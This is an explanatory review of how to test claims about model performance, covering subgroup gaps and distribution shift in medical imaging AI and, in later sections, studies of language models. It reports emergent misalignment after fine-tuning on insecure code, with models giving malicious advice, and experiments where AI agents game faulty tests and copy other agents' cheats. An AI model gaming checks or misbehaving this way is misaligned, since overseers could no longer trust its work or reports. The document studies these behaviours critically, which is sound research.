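Pfohl and colleagues show that even with correct labels and unlimited data, the best possible model will usually perform better for some groups than for others. Suppose the available tests put half the patients in one group at a 5% risk of a disease and the other half at 95%. The best model will be right 95% of the time. If the same tests put everyone in another group at a 40% risk, no model that uses only those tests can be right more than 60% of the time. Equal accuracy would require making the model worse for the first group. Better tests for the second group would be more useful.

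Which adjustment explains a gap depends on how the groups differ:

- If patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk in every group, and the model doesn't use group membership, matching the groups on those characteristics removes the gap.
- If only the prevalence differs and the disease looks the same in every group, comparing sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy removes it, again provided that the model doesn't use group membership.
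- In other cases, neither adjustment is enough. If the model gives every patient the best possible risk estimate for their group, matching on the estimated risk will remove the gap.

Researchers often don't know which of these applies, but they can use the adjustments as tests. In US census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income, but less of the gap when a model predicted who had public health insurance.

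A bad model can pass such a test. If the fracture detector misses many subtle fractures in both sexes, matching men and women on fracture type removes the gap. But a better detector might find many more of those fractures, and women would benefit most.

### Whether to adjust

The reason to adjust is that different causes need different remedies. Developers can train a model not to rely on chest drains, change a threshold that works poorly for one group, or pay for new labels, but each remedy fixes only one kind of problem. *Slicing Through Bias* warns that methods which equalise scores without addressing the cause often do so by lowering the score of the better-performing group.

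The argument against adjusting the gap between groups is that patients experience the unadjusted gap. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define bias as a difference in performance between groups, whatever its cause, and a sick patient whom a model declares healthy may go untreated. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences for patients could be just as harmful whatever the reason. Herlihy and colleagues make a similar point about speech recognition. If a system does worse for one group because that group's recordings are noisier, the harm is no smaller, though the cause suggests removing the noise.

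Adjustment can also hide a problem that needs fixing. If the women's fractures in the example look subtle because their hospital uses older scanners, matching on subtlety removes the scanners' effect from the comparison.

The two figures are useful for different decisions. A hospital considering the fracture detector needs to know that it misses 22% of women's fractures and 12% of men's. The developers need to know that most of the misses are subtle fractures, because a larger training set with the same few subtle fractures may not help.

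## Do subgroup results hold in a new population?

One way to forecast a fracture detector's score at a new hospital is to reweight its subgroup scores to match the patients there, but the forecast is right only if the score within each group stays the same. In published tests of a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, such forecasts were more than 10 points too high.

### Three ways a population can differ

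- **The mix of groups changes.** The new hospital treats more women, but the detector does as well on women there as it did at home. Reweighting by sex handles this.
- **The cases within a group change.** More of the women's X-rays are blurred, for example.
- **The relation between input and outcome changes.** The same X-ray would get a different label, perhaps because the new hospital's radiologists count hairline cracks as fractures.

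Suppose that at the original hospital the detector is wrong about 5% of women's sharp X-rays and 20% of their blurred ones, and that 80% of their X-rays are sharp. Its error rate for women is then 8%. At the new hospital only half of women's X-rays are sharp, which alone would raise the rate to 12.5%. The new hospital's different labelling also raises the error rates to 7% for sharp X-rays and 26% for blurred ones, so the actual rate is 16.5%. Reweighting by sex would still give a predicted rate of 8% for women.

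Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the change in a subgroup's error in the same way:

change in group A = (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A]

Z₀ and Z₁ are the average errors at the original hospital and the new one for cases with the same inputs. E₀ and E₁ are averages over each hospital's patients. The bracketed term is the effect of a different mix of cases (4.5 points in the example), and the last term is the effect of a different relation between inputs and outcome (4 points).

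The new hospital can estimate the 4.5 points without labelling anything, by counting its blurred X-rays and reweighting by sharpness as well as sex. The developers' own data must include enough sharp and blurred X-rays of women to score each group separately. Estimating the other 4 points requires labels from the new hospital, however finely the developers divide their own data.

A small change in overall performance can hide a large one in a subgroup. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. If the whole loss fell on a tenth of the patients, their accuracy would drop by 20 points. Their method tests whether either cause has reduced performance by more than a tolerated amount in any subgroup above a chosen size, then looks for variables that could explain the drop.

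### Checking the forecasts

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) published enough detail to compare reweighted forecasts with the actual results. They trained one model to name skin conditions from photographs of adults in two US states, then tested it on patients in Colombia and at skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Its score is the percentage of cases in which the right condition was among its top three guesses. They trained another model to predict whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days, using data from the general units of a Boston hospital, and tested it on the cardiac units.

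| Test | Score at home (%) | Reweighted forecast (%) | Actual score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin, Colombian adults (by age) | 88.5 | 88.5 | 76.9 |
| Skin, Australia and New Zealand (by age) | 88.5 | 88.4 | 70.9 |
| Hospital stay, cardiac units (by sex) | 78.6 | 78.7 | 79.7 |

The scores forecast for the skin model barely differ from its home score because it did almost equally well at every age there, with only about 1 point between the best and worst age groups. This similarity across ages did not hold elsewhere. In Colombia the gap was 12.9 points, with 81.9% for adults under 30 and 69.0% for those aged 65 or over, and in Australia and New Zealand it was 21.3 points.

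In the hospital-stay task, overall accuracy was slightly higher in the cardiac units than in the general units, but the gap between the sexes was wider. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 78.0% for women and from 79.2% to 80.7% for men, so the gap grew from 1.4 points (which the paper rounds to about 1) to 2.7. Most of the overall rise came from better predictions for men, and only about 0.2 points came from the larger share of men in the cardiac units (65%, compared with 50% in the general units).

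The wider gap could easily be due to chance. The home test set was a tenth of 17,641 patients, or roughly 880 of each sex, so the 95% margin of error on the 1.4-point gap is nearly 4 points. Schrouff and colleagues trained ten copies of the model, but testing them all on the same patients doesn't reduce that margin. The skin model's overall drop in performance is much too large to be due to chance.

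### A test for which shift occurred

Schrouff and colleagues also developed a test for what had changed. It begins with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the skin task, they assumed that age and sex affect which condition a patient has, and that all three affect the photograph. They then asked of each variable whether it still differs between the two sites after allowing for its direct causes:

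1. Train a classifier to tell from the direct causes alone which site a patient comes from.
2. Use its output to weight the patients, so that those causes have the same distribution at both sites.
3. Compare the variable's weighted average at the two sites, and repeat this on random resamples of the data.

Colombian patients were older, which alone would change how common each condition is. After weighting by age and sex, 3 of the 27 condition categories still differed significantly in frequency, so something besides age and sex had changed. The photographs also differed, even after weighting by condition. The test for photographs compares a model's predictions, because an image has too many dimensions to average usefully.

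Everything in the skin graph had therefore shifted at once. In the cardiac units, the test found differences in age, sex, five earlier illnesses and treatments, but not in laboratory results or length of stay after adjustment for the other variables. That negative result is weak because the classifier could tell the units apart with 87% accuracy. Few patients in one unit therefore had close counterparts in the other, and a comparison of few patients can miss a real difference. The test also depends on the assumed graph and can't account for anything unrecorded. Here the model had no data on the reason for admission, which probably caused most of the differences.

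A developer needs to know the type of shift because a remedy for one may not work for another. When Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the hospital-stay predictions to equalise error rates across ages, the accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units but rose from 7 to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

### Fair at home, unfair elsewhere

The largest study of this problem is *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), later published in *Nature Medicine* as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston. The models covered four tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training algorithms, 12 hyperparameter settings and three seeds. The team then tested models on outside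 data from CheXpert in California, two datasets from Maryland, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in how often a model classified sick patients as healthy.

Models with a higher overall AUC in Boston tended to have a higher overall AUC elsewhere, in every combination of task and grouping. Fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lung, the correlation between a model's gap between age groups in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations and below 0.5 in another three.

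The five outside datasets provide narrower evidence than their number suggests. Of these, only CheXpert recorded race, so half of the 16 combinations rest on it alone. The two Maryland datasets also share a source, as in Kale and Bajwa's replication.

In Boston, some models offered the best available trade-off, meaning that no other model had both a higher AUC and a smaller gap. Outside, those models often lost this position. Yang and colleagues explain why with a simple identity:

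outside gap = home gap + change for group 1 − change for group 2

Choosing a model by its home gap controls only the first term. One model trained on CheXpert called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate (a gap of −0.1 points). On the Boston data, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which gives a gap of 3.0, close to the reported 3.2. The larger rise for women could not be predicted from the home gap. Luck may also play a part, since the smallest of many measured gaps is probably smaller than that model's true gap.

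#### What predicted better transfer

Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a model using only home data, after excluding models with a poor AUC. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping, the average fairness gap was smaller when they chose the model whose internal features revealed least about a patient's group than when they chose the model with the smallest gap at home. They measured how much the features revealed by training a simple classifier to guess, for example, a patient's race from them. DANN, which penalises a model if a second network can guess the group from its features, had the smallest average gap on outside data of the training algorithms.

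The finding is plausible, since a model that relies on demographic clues will perform worse where those clues mean something different. But its statistical support is weaker than the paper's p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test on two sets of 42 results can't produce a p-value that small. It seems to come from 1,000 resamples of those results, and drawing more resamples would shrink it further without adding evidence.

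Removing group information can also do harm. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports that it substantially lowered accuracy for both groups when they were hard to tell apart, but helped the disadvantaged group without harming the other when a model could easily tell them apart. Sex can also be a cause of disease, as in breast cancer, and Yang and colleagues wouldn't want a model to ignore it in such cases.

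### Models that differ only in their seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a model's subgroup scores may depend on the random seed, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as a property of the method that produced the model. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the usual test set but behave differently elsewhere.

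Researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The lower average shows that the method handles pixelation badly. The wider spread shows that some of the 50 classifiers handle it worse than others, and accuracy on ordinary test images barely predicted which ones.

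Medical models showed the same pattern. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease had similar AUCs on the ordinary test set, but their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training (p = 0.007). For a skin model, the copies' accuracy on one skin type varied more than expected by chance (p = 0.03), but four skin types were tested and the result wouldn't be significant after correcting for that.

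D'Amour and colleagues tested copies of a model that predicts kidney injury by shifting the times in patients' records and removing blood tests that weren't needed for the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between copies, which suggests that they had relied to differing degrees on when doctors order tests. That timing may differ at another hospital. In a preliminary ablation, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the original test set. Developers may therefore be able to remove such a dependence without reducing performance on the original population.

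Choices other than the seed can have the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure from different but nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All had similar errors on British people in a large health database. Their errors on people classed as "non-British" varied far more, and the rank correlation between the predictors' errors in the two groups was only 0.135.

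Later work has extended the problem to comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another. Rankings can also reverse on new equipment. In *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the simpler of two versions of a model did slightly better on images like its training data but worse on images from a handheld device, where its balanced accuracy was 66.8%, against 69.1% for the fuller version. The reversal is only suggestive because the margins of about 3 points overlap. The difference in F1 score was larger (52.6% against 60.8%).

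### Testing on a new site

A random split puts patients from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, so it can't show how well the model works at another hospital. A more direct test is to hold out a whole site. With data from five hospitals, developers can train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat this until each hospital has been held out once. Holding out the most recent year of data tests whether the model still works as conditions change over time. External validation uses data from an institution that played no part in development. It is usually a harder test, because hospitals in one project may share equipment and labelling methods.

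Each of these tests includes all three kinds of change at once, so nobody has to assume that subgroup scores stay constant. But the sample that matters is the number of sites. Suppose a fracture detector finds 97%, 96%, 95%, 93% and 84% of fractures at five held-out hospitals. The average is 93%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If the next hospital is like a random draw from the same population, and rates are roughly normally distributed, a 95% range for it is

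93 ± 2.78 × 5.2 × √(1 + 1/5) = 93 ± 16

or from about 77% up to the maximum of 100%. Adding thousands of patients at the same five hospitals would hardly narrow it.

External validation is still far from routine. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found that only 27 tested a model at a centre that had supplied no training data. In those 27, accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points, and in a quarter of them it fell by at least 11.8. Only 11 of the 78 checked for differences between groups of mothers, and five found significant gaps of more than 5 points. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration didn't require external validation of clinical AI.

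### What subgroup analysis adds

When an external test is possible, breaking down its results by subgroup shows which groups gained or lost. In the length-of-stay task, women gained almost nothing, but a hospital that saw only the overall rise from 78.6% to 79.7% would have had no reason to look further. The breakdown also helps to find the cause. If reweighting the home scores to match the new mix of groups reproduces the new overall score, the different mix is probably enough to explain the change, though opposite changes within groups could cancel out. If it doesn't, as in Colombia, something has changed within the groups, and the developers need to look at the images and labels.

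Without outside data, the most useful subgroups to check are those that resemble the expected change. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency, using records from a German hospital. The model recognised 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but only 67% of those in records with no age. A hospital that often fails to record age should therefore expect the model to miss more of the most urgent cases, even if its patients are otherwise similar. Retraining the model with several random seeds would also show which subgroup scores depend on chance.

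Roller and colleagues propose that medical models come with something like a medicine's package insert, listing subgroup scores, the make-up of the training data and warnings about groups with too little data. A doctor could then see where a model is already known to be weak. But the skin model's insert would have shown nearly equal scores at every age, with no warning about older patients in Colombia.

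A small local test of 200 labelled cases would have been enough to show that the skin model's forecast was wrong. With that many cases, the 95% margin of error on a score of 77% is about 6 points, and the model fell short of its forecast in Colombia by more than 11. Finding the gap between age groups would have taken more cases.

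## How do these analyses test claims about the behaviour of language models?

AI safety researchers often claim that something causes a language model to behave in a certain way, for example that a kind of training data makes it malicious. Such a claim can fail for the same reasons as a claim about accuracy. It may hold for only one model, depend on one sentence in the instructions, or reflect how the researchers scored the answers.

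### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, for instance by giving malicious advice or declaring that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o did this in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, but almost never did it before the fine-tuning.

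Comparing the model with the original GPT-4o can't show that the insecure code was responsible, because any fine-tuning might weaken a model's good behaviour. Betley and colleagues therefore ran ablations that replaced part of the training data instead of leaving it out:

| Training data | Code is insecure | User gives a good reason for wanting it | Broad misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | Yes | No | Yes |
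| Secure code | No | No | No |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Yes | Yes | No |

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study that builds on this work, recounts that neither control dataset had the effect. The secure code rules out fine-tuning on code in general as the cause. The teaching version is more informative, because its answers contain the same insecure code and only the requests differ. Insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the misbehaviour, and the context in which the model supplies it also matters.

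However, the teaching version changes two things. The user has a harmless purpose, and the user openly asks for insecure code, so the assistant no longer deceives anyone. A version in which users ask for insecure code without giving a reason would separate the two changes.

The effect varied a good deal between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved more often when they had to answer in a format that resembled code, as in their training. The 20% figure therefore describes one model and one set of questions, and a test with ordinary questions could underestimate the problem in a coding assistant.

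Later work supports the broader claim that narrow training can cause wide misbehaviour. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from other harmful data, such as bad medical advice, in three families of models and in models as small as 500 million parameters. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to cheat on harmless tasks also led to other misbehaviour. Because these studies changed the data as well as the models, they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. Betley and colleagues' main dataset consisted entirely of flawed answers, so its results can't show what a small share of such answers would do in a large training set.

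### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's behaviour can also change without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents (models that work through a task using tools) cheat more after seeing another agent cheat. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

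Vaid ran 17 experiments and recorded the design, sample size, analysis and a predicted range for the results before each one. In one, teams of agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a cheat the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. If agents cheat more on some problems than others, those who see a teammate cheat tend to be working on a problem where they would have cheated anyway. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats, and one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

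The 44% is itself surprising, since only 7% of agents had cheated when working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Conditions from three of the experiments, all with the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna, show what each element contributes:

| Cheat in the record | Sentence about acceptance | "Accepted" label on the cheat | Agents who cheated |
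| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | – | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No | Yes | – | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Yes | No | No | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Yes | No | Yes | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Yes | Yes | No | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The 44% in this table comes from agents working alone, so the cheating that Vaid describes as emerging spontaneously in teams seems to have come from the instructions rather than teamwork.

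Vaid favours the explanation that cheating spreads because acceptance acts as permission. Labels do matter, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had overturned the acceptance. But 64% of agents copied a cheat that carried no sign of approval. Much of the spread may occur because a cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that honest code can't. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. The particular cheat also mattered, as agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases but those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

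The total of six frontier models and 20,111 agents overstates the evidence across models, because five of the six models come from OpenAI and gpt-5.6-luna accounts for 80% of the agents. An agent that worked for three rounds also counts three times in the total. When agents could see a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Two small open models also cheated more after seeing one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This ordering of the models may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

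Vaid also concludes that cheating generalises to new tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 168 agents in each group. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The carry-over therefore seems to depend on the earlier cheat still being in the agent's conversation. All the new tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so it is unknown whether the same agents would, for example, falsify a report.

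### How long a task can AI agents complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated how long skilled people needed for each of 170 tasks, mostly by timing them, and then fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

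Here t is the human time for a task, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, that horizon was about 110 minutes.

The paper's main claim is that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time depends heavily on the period and the tasks. The last column below converts each estimate into a yearly growth factor, 2^(365/doubling time in days).

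| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time (days) | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original set | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 | 3.4 times |
| Original set | 2024 | 143 | 5.9 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Late 2023 to 2024 | About 70 | 37 times |
| Original set | 2023 to late 2025 | 165 | 4.6 times |
| Revised set | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 | 6.9 times |
| Original set | 2024 to late 2025 | 109 | 10 times |
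| Revised set | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 | 17 times |

The revised set comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the number of tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Although neither model had changed, GPT-5's estimated horizon went from 16 times as long as GPT-4's to 59 times as long.

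METR also moved to different testing software at the same time and checked the effect separately. On the original tasks, the switch lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. On the revised tasks, each of the three models tested in both systems got nearly the same result in both, so most of the change in the trend probably came from revising the tasks.

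#### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, it moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If all the human times are too long by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and models reach any given horizon log₂ 2.3 ≈ 1.2 doubling times later than estimated.

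*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that systematic errors in the human task times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the human times were estimates, and they were too low for the easiest tasks. This understates the horizons of weak models, which makes later progress look faster. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks in METR's data, which could have a similar effect. The data is also weakest for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its revised set. *On the estimation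 and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

#### Stricter scoring

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizons four to six times shorter but barely changes the doubling time, which becomes 204 days. Kwa and colleagues also scored tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. The horizon also depends on who is timed doing the tasks. On a few of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a two-hour horizon based on newcomers' times could be less than half an hour if based on experts' times.

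All of these tasks have answers that a program can check, but a model's code might pass every test and still be unfit to use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, notes that performance drops substantially when the work is assessed as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

#### What happened next

The original paper also tested the sensitivity of its forecast by combining a small multiverse analysis with random changes to the tasks, runs, models and human times. The resulting forecast was that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) around mid-2029, with an 80% range of about two years. If the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025 continued, they would reach it in 2027 or even late 2026.

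By spring 2026, the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR responded in its November update with longer, more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

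This allows a rough test of the earlier trends. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of 207 days predicts a horizon of about 13 hours by November 2026, and 143 days predicts about 31 hours. The reported figure is around 40 hours. The change of tasks makes the comparison inexact, but the recent 143-day trend gave the better forecast. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027.

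Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time for tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence about how quickly models are improving at work whose quality is harder to check.

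### Getting it right every time

Benchmarks usually report the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single try. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues instead measured how often models succeed consistently on questions that are easy for people, such as counting objects in a picture. The test has 136 families of prompts, each made up of an original question and three close variants, which might rename the objects or rearrange the picture. The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models.

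If a model gets c of the six tries right, the chance that four tries drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct tries, that is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying this figure across the four prompts gives the family score, the chance that all 16 tries are correct. Suppose a model makes a single mistake in the 24 tries for a family. Its single-try accuracy is 96%, but its family score is 33%.

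| Model | Single try (%) | All four tries at one prompt (%) | All 16 tries in a family (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

Some of this decline is expected, because any stricter standard lowers the score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and at random, its family score would be 0.978^16, or 70%. Its actual score is higher, at 92.4%, because its errors are concentrated in a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong. Repeating a prompt therefore adds little information about this model, and most of the drop comes from the variants. GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, is also inconsistent when the same prompt is repeated.

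Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures on these tasks, since the models solve at least one prompt in nearly every family. But a model that solves three prompts in a family may still be unable to solve the fourth. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, which looks more like inability than inconsistency.

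#### The errors by type

Grouping the wrong answers by cause shows more clearly what needs fixing. About 73% were visual perception errors, mainly misjudging a position or direction (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and overlooked a changed detail. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge agreed with it in 84% of cases.

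Prompts with an image make up 58% of the prompts but account for at least 73% of the errors. This implies an error rate about twice as high as on the text-only prompts, or higher if some of the other errors also involved images. The mix of prompts alone therefore does not explain the share of errors.

Comparing the slices also helps predict which remedy will work. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. More reasoning would therefore probably do little to reduce its visual errors.

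The scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed. They tested people only on the original questions, with one try each. People were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores, and nobody has measured how consistently people answer all four variants.

### When rewording changes the question

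All four results depend partly on wording, and a change in wording can change the meaning. If a photograph of a room shows someone outside the window, "How many people are in this room?" and "How many people can you see?" have different answers, so a model should answer them differently.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how hard it is to avoid such differences. After excluding questions that people found difficult, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the remaining 251 families for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that weren't faithful to the original. Some of the remaining variants may still differ in difficulty. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three prompts together. If each model were merely sensitive to wording in its own way, the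 failures should be spread more evenly. Testing people on that variant would show whether it is harder for everyone or exposes a weakness that the models share.

Scoring can create another artefact. A program that accepts only "B" will mark an answer wrong if a new prompt leads the model to write out the text of option B instead. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that much of the reported sensitivity came from this kind of rigid scoring. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, scores varied much less between prompts and the models' ranking became more stable.

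An AI judge can be sensitive to wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers 825 conditions across 12 datasets and six families of judges, and reports that instructions meant to be equivalent produced systematically different verdicts. Replacing a rigid scoring program with an AI judge may therefore remove one source of sensitivity and introduce another.

A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so part of its inconsistency is not due to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items, separates this part from the effect of rewording. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 6% of items when it sees identical instructions twice, and on 10% when the second set is reworded. Only about 4 percentage points can then be due to the rewording. The benchmark rewords only the instructions, not the items, which makes it less likely that the question has changed.

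In other studies, the sensitivity to wording or format is itself the finding. Vaid's sentence about acceptance raised cheating from 6% to 44%. The sentence tells agents how the check works, so it isn't a neutral rewording, but a company could easily include such a sentence without expecting it to encourage cheating. The effect of code-like formats on Betley and colleagues' models is also a real property of those models. It shows which situations bring out the misbehaviour, and averaging over formats would hide it.

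Researchers can often use three inexpensive checks to tell whether a model's apparent sensitivity to wording is real or an artefact. They can ask people to answer both versions of a question, repeat the original wording to measure ordinary variation in the model's answers, and grade a sample of the answers by hand. If people treat the versions as the same question and the model's answers still differ more between versions than between repeats, the model itself is sensitive to the change in wording.
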